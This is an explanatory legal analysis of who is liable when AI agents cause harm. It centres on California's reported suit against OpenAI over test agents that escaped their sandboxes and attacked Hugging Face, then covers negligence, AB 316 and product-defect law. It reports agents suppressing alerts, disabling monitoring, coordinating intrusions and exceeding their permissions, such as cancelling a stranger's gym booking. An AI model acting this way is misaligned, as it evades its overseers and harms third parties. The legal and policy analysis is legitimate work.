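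The deception claim is the simpler of the two. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes that could contain them. Bonta alleges that the company knew its safeguards were insufficient, broke its own internal policies and continued anyway. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

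This approach avoids almost every puzzle about autonomous agents, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it did without deciding what goals the agents had or whether anyone intended the attack. But it depends on the company having made promises. A laboratory that ran the same tests just as carelessly, but had never said anything reassuring about them, would not face this claim. The state would have to argue instead that the testing itself was unfair or unlawful.

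Bonta's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and in places refer to it as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as though the company had carried it out. They dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction. In their account, OpenAI knew that these models took destructive and deceptive steps to finish their tasks, but it removed the usual protections and put the models in a flawed environment. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

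Some of this has support from outside the state's legal team. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had involved the question of what would happen once models could hack through the infrastructure around them to reach their objectives. If colleagues discussed that danger years ago, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. But it is much easier to predict that one agent might escape than that hundreds would organise themselves through a package service and attack another company together. Negligence law governs how much of an event the defendant must have foreseen.

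The complaint also describes intrusions into databases of widely used code, informational websites, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's own critical systems. These make it harder to treat the July attack as a freak event. The count of more than 80 incidents calls for some caution, because it doesn't show how serious each one was and the state says that OpenAI has refused to provide the details. The state's lawyers write that the company answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also quotes this passage. The lawyers plead all of this "on information and belief", the usual wording for allegations that a party thinks are true but has not yet proved. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against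 OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated the main charge in his newsletter on 22 November, but no court has yet tested it.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The point about other laboratories may win some sympathy, and it could matter if a court considers what careful companies do. But it is an awkward reply to the charge that the harm was foreseeable, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI had every reason to expect it.

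### What the state wants from the court

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution of money or property the company improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Barmann writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the state is not suing over a loss of its own, and the complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, penalties and "other equitable relief".

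The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. Court orders probably matter more than the penalties, because they could let a judge tell OpenAI how it must contain and monitor its tests. SB 53 gives nobody that power, since it leaves each company to write its own framework.

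Hugging Face would get little from restitution, which returns what a defendant took from people. Its likely losses are different, such as the staff time spent investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems.

### Why a state can sue over a public nuisance

In law, a nuisance is an interference with something that other people are entitled to enjoy. It is private if, for example, a factory's smoke ruins one neighbour's garden, and public if it interferes with a right that the community shares, as when the factory poisons a river that a whole town uses. The state sues on the community's behalf to stop a public nuisance, so it doesn't have to show that a particular person was injured and lost money. This makes public nuisance an attractive claim in cases about AI agents, whose worst harms may not have happened yet.

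The state does have to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable and that the defendant helped to create it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That precedent may explain why Bonta's lawyers put "knowingly" in the first sentence of their account. They allege that OpenAI knew about the danger in its tests, but they don't have to allege that it wanted, or even expected, an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

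Florida had already called ChatGPT a public nuisance in its suit of June 2026, an approach that The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* described as unusual. That suit concerns a product that OpenAI supplies to willing customers, who use it in their own homes. California's claim is much more like the traditional case of the factory and the river, because it concerns something OpenAI does on its own premises whose effects reach strangers who never dealt with the company.

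The state still faces two difficulties. The first is that Hugging Face is a single company, so an attack on its servers looks at first like a private wrong. Bonta answers that everyone who relies on a connected computer must now bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments. Barmann notes that Bonta's office also fears for power grids, hospitals and banks, but a judge may hesitate to find a substantial interference in an attack that has not occurred. The second difficulty is that OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to stop, because it says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The state would then need to prove that the danger continues, and the other incidents may be more useful for that than the attack on Hugging Face.

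### What Hugging Face itself could claim

The state's case doesn't prevent Hugging Face from suing separately for its losses. The company has several possible claims under US law, but there is an obstacle to each one.

| Claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law | Intent: nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter these servers |
| Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with another's movable property, including computers | Intent again, and proof of actual harm to the computers or their use |
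| Negligence | Foreseeability, and the economic loss rule, which restricts claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them, and it is disputed whether software counts as a product |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | A court would have to add AI testing to a short list of such activities |
| Vicarious liability | An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person that can commit a wrong |
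| Public nuisance, as a private claimant | Special injury: the claimant's harm must differ in kind from the public's |
| Unfair Competition Law, as a private claimant | The claimant must have lost money or property, and the law offers no damages |

The hacking law is the clearest example of how much the legal result can depend on a human purpose. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion. The harm to Hugging Face's servers would have been the same, but Chaudhry said this would be a dangerous act of cyber-espionage and probably a crime under that law, and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

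Negligence looks like the best of these claims. It depends on how OpenAI ran its tests, and Hugging Face could use much of the evidence that Bonta is trying to obtain. Hugging Face should also be able to show the special injury required for a public nuisance claim, since it was the one company whose servers 700 agents attacked, but it would have the same difficulty as the state in showing that the nuisance was public. The owners of the five datasets may find it easier to complain to Hugging Face, with which they have a contract, than to pursue OpenAI, which would add to the losses Hugging Face has to recover.

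### The White House's preference for lawsuits

These obstacles matter for national policy because the Trump administration has said that it would rather rely on liability than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, makes the same argument. Stanciuc, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that current law makes creators liable in the way Bessent describes. They said that the hacking law requires intent, and that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be liable for an agent's actions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that if an agent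 does something that would be a crime if a person did it, current law could leave nobody liable.

Weil's warning is probably too gloomy for the Hugging Face case. The dispute between builder and user does not arise there, and if the state's allegations are true, OpenAI was careless in ways that count as ordinary negligence. The warning applies much better when a developer took every reasonable precaution, or when a business was running someone else's model and the business and the developer blame each other. Members of Congress have proposed bills to fill parts of this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have one on developers who fail to limit their models' hacking skills, and Representative Lori Trahan has drafted one that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

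The administration has also found that it needs more than lawsuits. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force said it would not tolerate delayed notification, a demand much like the reporting duty that SB 53 did not impose on OpenAI in July. Private lawsuits depend on such reports. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to AI agents, but OpenAI did not publicly identify the models as its own until 21 July. Without that admission, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue on its eight possible claims.

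## Can negligence law reach conduct that nobody predicted?

Negligence depends less on intent than the other claims open to Hugging Face. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and people value AI agents partly for finding methods nobody expected. If surprise were a complete defence, legal risk would be lowest for the least predictable agents.

American courts break a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual causation, proximate cause and injury. Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. A developer who persuades the judge that it could not have foreseen the AI system's conduct can therefore end the case before a jury hears it.

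### Does the developer owe a stranger any care?

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer had no contract with the patient, but a negligence claim has not required one since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car he had bought from a dealer. *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) is more useful to the developer. A railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. The same court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody would have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was.

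States now differ. Oregon's courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable at this stage, while Iowa's and Nebraska's presume a duty unless there is a strong policy reason against it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. The hospital agent's developer could argue there that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the claim before trial. Kentucky's courts gave up a similar approach because judges were dismissing too many claims.

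Abungu wants judges in states like New York to treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty of care. The developer could still tell the jury that it had been careful. This seems right, since how surprising the agent's behaviour was depends on evidence, which juries are there to weigh.

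### Losses of money alone

The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face or the stranger at the gym. Courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender lost money by relying on it. The court rejected the lender's claim. Judges worry that a single mistake could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people. They do allow claims for financial loss that follows from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's own property, so a pedestrian hit by a car can claim lost wages.

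*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, describes an imaginary case very close to Hugging Face's. An agent repeatedly enters a company's online database without destroying anything, but the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers this company no remedy, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working. Hugging Face would therefore want evidence that OpenAI's agents altered its data or disrupted its service.

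To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a human did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some precedent. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who committed fraud. The claimants' loss was purely financial, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Similarly, a developer with worrying test results knows or should know about the risk from its agent.

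Many people's claims would depend on such a duty. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists the hacked company's shareholders and customers whose data the agent exposed among those who might sue after a breach. A shareholder's ordinary negligence claim against the developer would probably fail because the shareholder loses only money.

### Breach and the price of a safeguard

If there is a duty, the jury must decide whether the developer was as careful as a reasonable developer would have been. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant who omits the precaution is careless if:

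B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. That is more than $2 million, so a reasonable developer would install the safeguard. B includes the engineers' pay, any delay, and any useful work that the agent can no longer do.

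The result depends on an estimate that nobody may be able to make. Barge owners have long experience of barges breaking loose, but the developer of a new kind of agent has no such record. With the same safeguard and the same possible loss, the answer changes with P:

| Cut in the chance of the loss | Expected saving | Is it careless to omit the $2 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.5 million | No |
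| 0.4 percentage points | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 percentage point | $5 million | Yes |
| 2 percentage points | $10 million | Yes |

If the engineers can say only that the true figure is between 0.1 and 2 points, each side can use the formula to support its case.

However, ignorance does not excuse every failure to take precautions, because some precautions are so cheap that the estimate of the risk hardly matters. A $20,000 confirmation step breaks even if it cuts the chance of the same loss by 0.004 percentage points.

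Testing is also a precaution. Suppose the engineers think the $2 million safeguard has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by only 0.1 points and a 10% chance of cutting it by 2 points. Its expected saving is $1.45 million, so they may reasonably leave it out. But a reliable test would have a 10% chance of showing that the safeguard would save $10 million, a net gain of $8 million, so the test is worth $800,000. If the test costs $300,000, a developer that skips it has been careless, and cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know how large the risk was.

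Juries seldom do sums like these. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, defends existing law but accepts that Hand's test is hard to apply to AI. Jurors can also judge a company's conduct without estimating probabilities. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A juror could conclude that a company running tens of thousands of hacking agents should have noticed sooner.

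### How generally to describe the risk

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how somebody describes it. Here are three descriptions of what happened at the gym:

- An agent may exceed its permissions.
- An agent trying to get its user a place may interfere with other customers' bookings.
- An agent may remove the first person on a gym's waiting list, as a test, through a cancellation function that doesn't check who is asking.

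The stranger's lawyer would choose the first description, because it makes nearly everything an agent does wrong foreseeable, and the developer's lawyer would choose the last, because it makes almost none of it foreseeable.

Courts generally don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury. For proximate cause, a Connecticut court asked whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The middle description fits that test best. It is specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as making the agent ask before it changes another person's booking, and it doesn't require the developer to have known about a flaw in one gym's software.

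Some negligence claims have failed because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Abungu would leave the law on breach and proximate cause unchanged, arguing that juries already give both sides a fair chance. That may be too optimistic, because a developer will argue that its agent caused harm through just such a chain of events. A proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, which Abungu also discusses, would help claimants more by having judges treat a harm as foreseeable if the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

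Abungu's further reason for siding with claimants is that developers choose to build systems they cannot predict. Engineers decide which details of a problem to specify and which to leave out, decisions Abungu calls "abstraction choices". In reinforcement learning, for example, developers specify what earns a reward and let the model find its own way of earning it. Some simpler models are easier to understand, but developers often reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale.

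A developer can choose whether to release an agent and how much access to give it, even if it has no real alternative design because a simple decision tree could not do the agent's job. A developer that knows it cannot predict its agent's methods has a good reason to limit that access.

### What evaluations and past incidents prove

A developer's own research can undermine its claim that it could not have foreseen a harm. Lawyers can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew or could have foreseen, which *Operational Agency* (2026) describes as a well-established principle in product liability law. If a published evaluation reported that a model got round access controls to finish its tasks, and a customer's agent later does the same, the developer can hardly argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

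Courts also consider what a defendant should have known, so incidents at other companies count. According to Independent Tribune, Meta said that an outside evaluator's misconfiguration gave one of its models internet access during testing. After that and the Hugging Face attack, any developer that tests hacking agents has been warned about weak isolation. But courts try to avoid hindsight, so an incident in July 2026 proves little about what a developer should have expected when it released a model in May.

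The same reasoning applies to users, but more slowly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, not all of which the user can foresee. It predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers become widely known. They may already be widely known among lawyers who file AI-written documents. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that a model's fabrications are a foreseeable engineering risk if they follow in a calculable way from its design and input. If so, a lawyer who signs a filing that contains them could not claim they were unforeseeable.

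A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour creates documents that a claimant can later use as evidence against it, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Failing to test can itself be careless, as in the $300,000 example, but a claimant may struggle to prove what a missing test would have found. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose it.

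### Would care have made a difference?

The claimant must also show factual causation, usually by proving that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. *Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper, explains why agents complicate this. In its example of a model drafting an email, the chain of events is short. The user asks for the text, the model writes it and the user decides what to do with it. An agent produces a long, branching chain that outsiders can only partly see.

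When a case is about a missing safeguard, courts can trace causation without explaining the model's inner workings. If the gym agent had needed Andrew's approval before cancelling anything, he would presumably have refused, and the stranger would have kept the place in the queue. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and machine contributions become so entangled that courts should stop trying to trace causation and adopt strict liability or no-fault schemes instead, which goes too far for cases like this one.

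Their argument is much stronger when the alleged carelessness was in training or testing. Suppose proper testing would have had a 40% chance of revealing the hospital agent's flaw. The patient's family cannot show that testing would probably have prevented the death, so under the ordinary rule they receive nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice law, in which some courts award the total loss multiplied by the probability that proper treatment would have prevented it. If the family's loss were $1 million, they would receive $400,000. The European Union considered but did not adopt a different rule, under which courts would have presumed causation once a victim had proved fault and harm.

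### The agent's choice as a superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later, independent event, such as an unexpected crime, that breaks the chain of causation. Abungu cites Benhamou and Ferland, who extend this idea to AI and argue that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a human error and the injury.

An agent's behaviour is unlike the act of a passing stranger, because it results from the developer's training and the user's instructions. If a driver parks on a hill without the handbrake and the car rolls into a shop, the rolling does not excuse the driver, because it is the danger the handbrake was there to prevent. Likewise, if a developer was careless because its agent might interfere with other people's bookings, that interference cannot break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

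In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. The airline tried a bolder version of the argument, claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. California's legislators knew of the case when they considered AB 316, a bill to prohibit such arguments.

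### What AB 316 prohibits and what it leaves open

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

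The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it on 2 September 2025, and the final text preserves:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability
- evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, meaning how much of the blame somebody else should bear

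If the gym case had happened in California, Andrew could not defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. He could still argue that he had no reason to expect it to remove anyone. The developers could argue that Andrew gave the agent too much freedom, or that the booking company should have checked who was cancelling. The stranger would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and a loss, because AB 316 creates no new liability and doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

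The hard cases will be those where a developer argues that no reasonable company could have foreseen what its agent decided to do. That defense combines the prohibited argument about autonomy with the permitted argument about foreseeability, and the section provides no test for separating them. Judges will probably admit the evidence and tell jurors that the agent's independence is not in itself an excuse.

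AB 316 may therefore change few verdicts. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the prohibited defence, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition mainly saves claimants the time and money needed to defeat that defence.

### Proving carelessness from the outside

The best evidence of what an agent did is usually in logs that the developer or user controls. Axios reported in August 2026 that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. An injured person can also ask a company to preserve documents, and can demand them once a lawsuit is under way, but needs enough information to start one. Judges may also seal company records to protect trade secrets, so the next victim may have to build a case without them.

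Claimants can sometimes use the accident itself as evidence of negligence. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an event that rarely happens without it. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how the warehouse staff had mishandled it. Similarly, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

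One version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. OpenAI might meet that condition for its own test, but nobody had exclusive control in the gym case. A more flexible version applies if this type of accident usually happens because people in the defendant's position were careless. That version works when a driver runs a red light, because everyone knows what a competent driver does, but nobody yet knows how often a carefully built agent will exploit a flaw in a website.

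Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness whenever an agent clearly malfunctions, including when it does something seriously unlawful by human standards or violates clear expectations of safety. The developer could respond with evidence of its precautions. The proposal would greatly help claimants who cannot afford a long technical investigation. But if careful developers' agents also malfunction fairly often, jurors would sometimes infer carelessness where there was none, and the proposal would be closer to strict liability than its supporters may intend.

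Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

The lack of settled standards makes verdicts harder to predict. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects courts in different places to take inconsistent approaches because there is no single federal standard.

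Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs did not have them. An AI company would face the same problem if it defended weak containment by saying that its competitors did no better.

Claimants may struggle to find experts who could explain better practice to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent evaluators used to work at the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also depend on those companies for access to models, which gives the evaluators a reason not to testify for claimants.

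### Careful developers and unpaid victims

Herbosch believes that negligence and product liability can handle today's agents with limited changes. Developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, and they can spread the cost through their prices. Negligence also covers users who understand a system's risks and ignore them. Ramakrishnan adds that much of the benefit of an AI model goes to people who pay its developer nothing, so a developer that had to pay for every harm might not release a model that would do more good than harm.

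The main objection to negligence is that a careful developer owes its victims nothing. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $500 million loss remains after the developer has installed the $2 million safeguard. Suppose that removing another percentage point would cost $6 million. The expected saving is only $5 million, so Hand's formula does not require the developer to do it. If the loss then occurs, the victims bear all $500 million. Herbosch argues that in some cases society should carry part of the risk of AI to encourage innovation, but negligence leaves this risk with the people the agent happens to injure.

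A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues that whoever deploys an AI model should be liable for its actions regardless of fault. Otherwise, it argues, companies will invest in bureaucratic processes that make them blameless instead of in reducing harm. That is a danger if juries judge a company's care by the quality of its paperwork.

Liability without fault would not make every precaution worthwhile. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its agent caused would still not spend $6 million to prevent $5 million in harm. But it would have to compensate the victims and count that expense when deciding whether to release the agent.

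## Is a misbehaving AI agent a defective product?

A developer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, but it may still have to compensate people harmed by its agent if the agent was defective. How much this helps them depends on what counts as a defect.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a single bottle. A design defect makes every unit unsafe, as when a ladder's feet are too narrow. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk they could have avoided, as when a cleaning fluid's label doesn't say that mixing it with bleach produces poisonous gas.

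Suppose that Andrew told his agent to follow the gym's rules and it removed the stranger anyway. The stranger's lawyer might call this a manufacturing defect, because liability is strictest for that kind of defect. The bottle maker pays for the cracked bottle even if it inspected every one. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and this agent departed from any such description. But a manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in one unit, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so there is no sound copy to compare the faulty one with.

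A warning claim is also awkward because warnings reach the user rather than the stranger. A notice that the agent may exploit flaws in websites might have made Andrew more careful, but if he ignored it, the stranger would be no better off.

Design defect is the category of product defect that best fits a misbehaving AI agent. A design can cause behaviour that its designers never intended, as when a footbridge sways under a crowd. This weakens a developer's objection that nobody designed the agent's behaviour because the engineers only chose the training data and rewards and the model learned the rest.

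### What people expect of an agent

Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The gym case probably qualifies, because nobody needs an expert to know that a booking assistant shouldn't cancel strangers' bookings. The sandbox case probably doesn't, because jurors have no everyday experience of how well a sandbox should contain a thousand cooperating agents.

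A stranger harmed by an AI agent did not buy the product and may never have heard of it, but California has allowed bystanders to sue since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). If a defect is judged by what ordinary people expect, the standard falls as failures become widely known. After the headlines of summer 2026, a developer could argue that ordinary people now expect agents to misbehave. By that argument, each new incident would make the next one less likely to count as a defect.

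### What a safer design would be

Under the other test, courts weigh a design's risks against its utility. In the test's usual form, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. California's rule is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

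The alternative design for a ladder is one with wider feet. The obvious equivalent for a trained model is the same model with different training, but that alternative is very hard to prove. The claimant's expert would have to train one, which may cost more than the claim is worth, and the new model might behave worse in some other way. A competitor's model that passes the same test is cheaper evidence, though the developer will say it is a different product with different abilities.

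Claimants will find it easier to prove a defect in the software around the model than in the model itself. An expert can run the agent on the same task a thousand times as sold, then a thousand times with a rule that it must ask before changing anyone else's records. If the agent removes other people's records in 12 runs without the rule and in none with it, the claimant can show the jury a safer alternative design. But the expert needs the version of the model that caused the harm, and the developer may have retired it.

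These runs also help with rare failures. Even well-designed products sometimes hurt people, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove a defect, but a product that rarely fails can still be defective. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent makes a million decisions a year and wrongly delays an urgent patient once in every 100,000, or ten times a year. If the average harm is $200,000, the yearly total is $2 million. Requiring a nurse's approval before the agent delays any urgent patient would mean 5,000 approvals a year at $40 each and would catch nine of the ten errors. The hospital would spend $200,000 to prevent $1.8 million of harm, so an agent without this step is probably defective even though 99.999% of its decisions are fine. If human schedulers make more mistakes, that counts towards the agent's utility, but it doesn't justify leaving out a cheap improvement.

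Courts sometimes infer a defect from the accident alone, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and nothing else explains this one. In the gym case, the developer would blame the flaw in the booking software, but that flaw explains only how the agent could remove the stranger, not why it tried to.

### Sharkey's case for product liability

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability can work for systems that keep learning. Her model is the American treatment of medical devices, in which a regulator and the courts both have a role. The regulator can't foresee every problem before approving a device, especially if the device changes afterwards. Lawsuits reveal what went wrong, and the regulator can use that information to improve its rules. Sharkey also follows the economic view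 that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which for a flaw in a model is nearly always the developer.

The most serious objection is that design-defect law amounts to negligence. The hospital calculation above applies Learned Hand's negligence formula to a product, and a developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution would usually win under either theory, leaving its victims uncompensated. Product liability still makes a practical difference in a state like California, where the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, and it lets a victim sue sellers who were not careless.

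Critics also point out that an agent has no fixed purpose. A ladder maker can list the ways people use ladders, but the same general-purpose agent may book gym classes and edit a company's accounts, on instructions its developer never sees. This argument is stronger about training than about safeguards, because a developer can build an agent that asks before deleting other people's things without foreseeing that someone will use it to book gym classes.

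### Do American courts treat AI as a product?

Some courts treat software as a product for some purposes. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to treat New Jersey's software for assessing criminal defendants as a product, because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in its messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on that distinction.

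Lawyers continue to plead such claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* is a complaint by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and that the model confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. His claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, but these are still allegations.

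Agents may fit product law more easily than chatbots do. Cancelling a booking is an action, so a developer would struggle to describe it as the expression of an idea. Physical products raise even less doubt. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about driver-assistance software, the car was clearly a product.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software counted.

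The recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirm that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading developers are, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially, so the OpenClaw project might be exempt, but Anthropic would not be.

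A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, so a stranger's claim doesn't depend on what the buyer knew. A long list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The claimant doesn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the recitals, a company that builds a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays responsible for any harm that behaviour causes.

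The limits are in the list of damage. Only human beings can claim, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss or breaches of privacy on their own. Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company. The stranger at the gym could not claim either, because the altered waiting list was the gym's business data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive won't change that.

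A case would qualify if someone asked an agent to tidy a shared family folder and it permanently deleted a cousin's photographs. The cousin is a third party and the data are private, so the developer may have to pay to restore them. If the cousin has a free backup, there is probably no material loss. Compensation for distress depends on national law.

### Updates, evidence and defences

A traditional manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its control. Under the directive, a developer that can still update its agent keeps control of it, and loses this defence if the defect comes from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The recitals add that if continuous learning changes a system substantially, the changed system counts as a new product from that moment.

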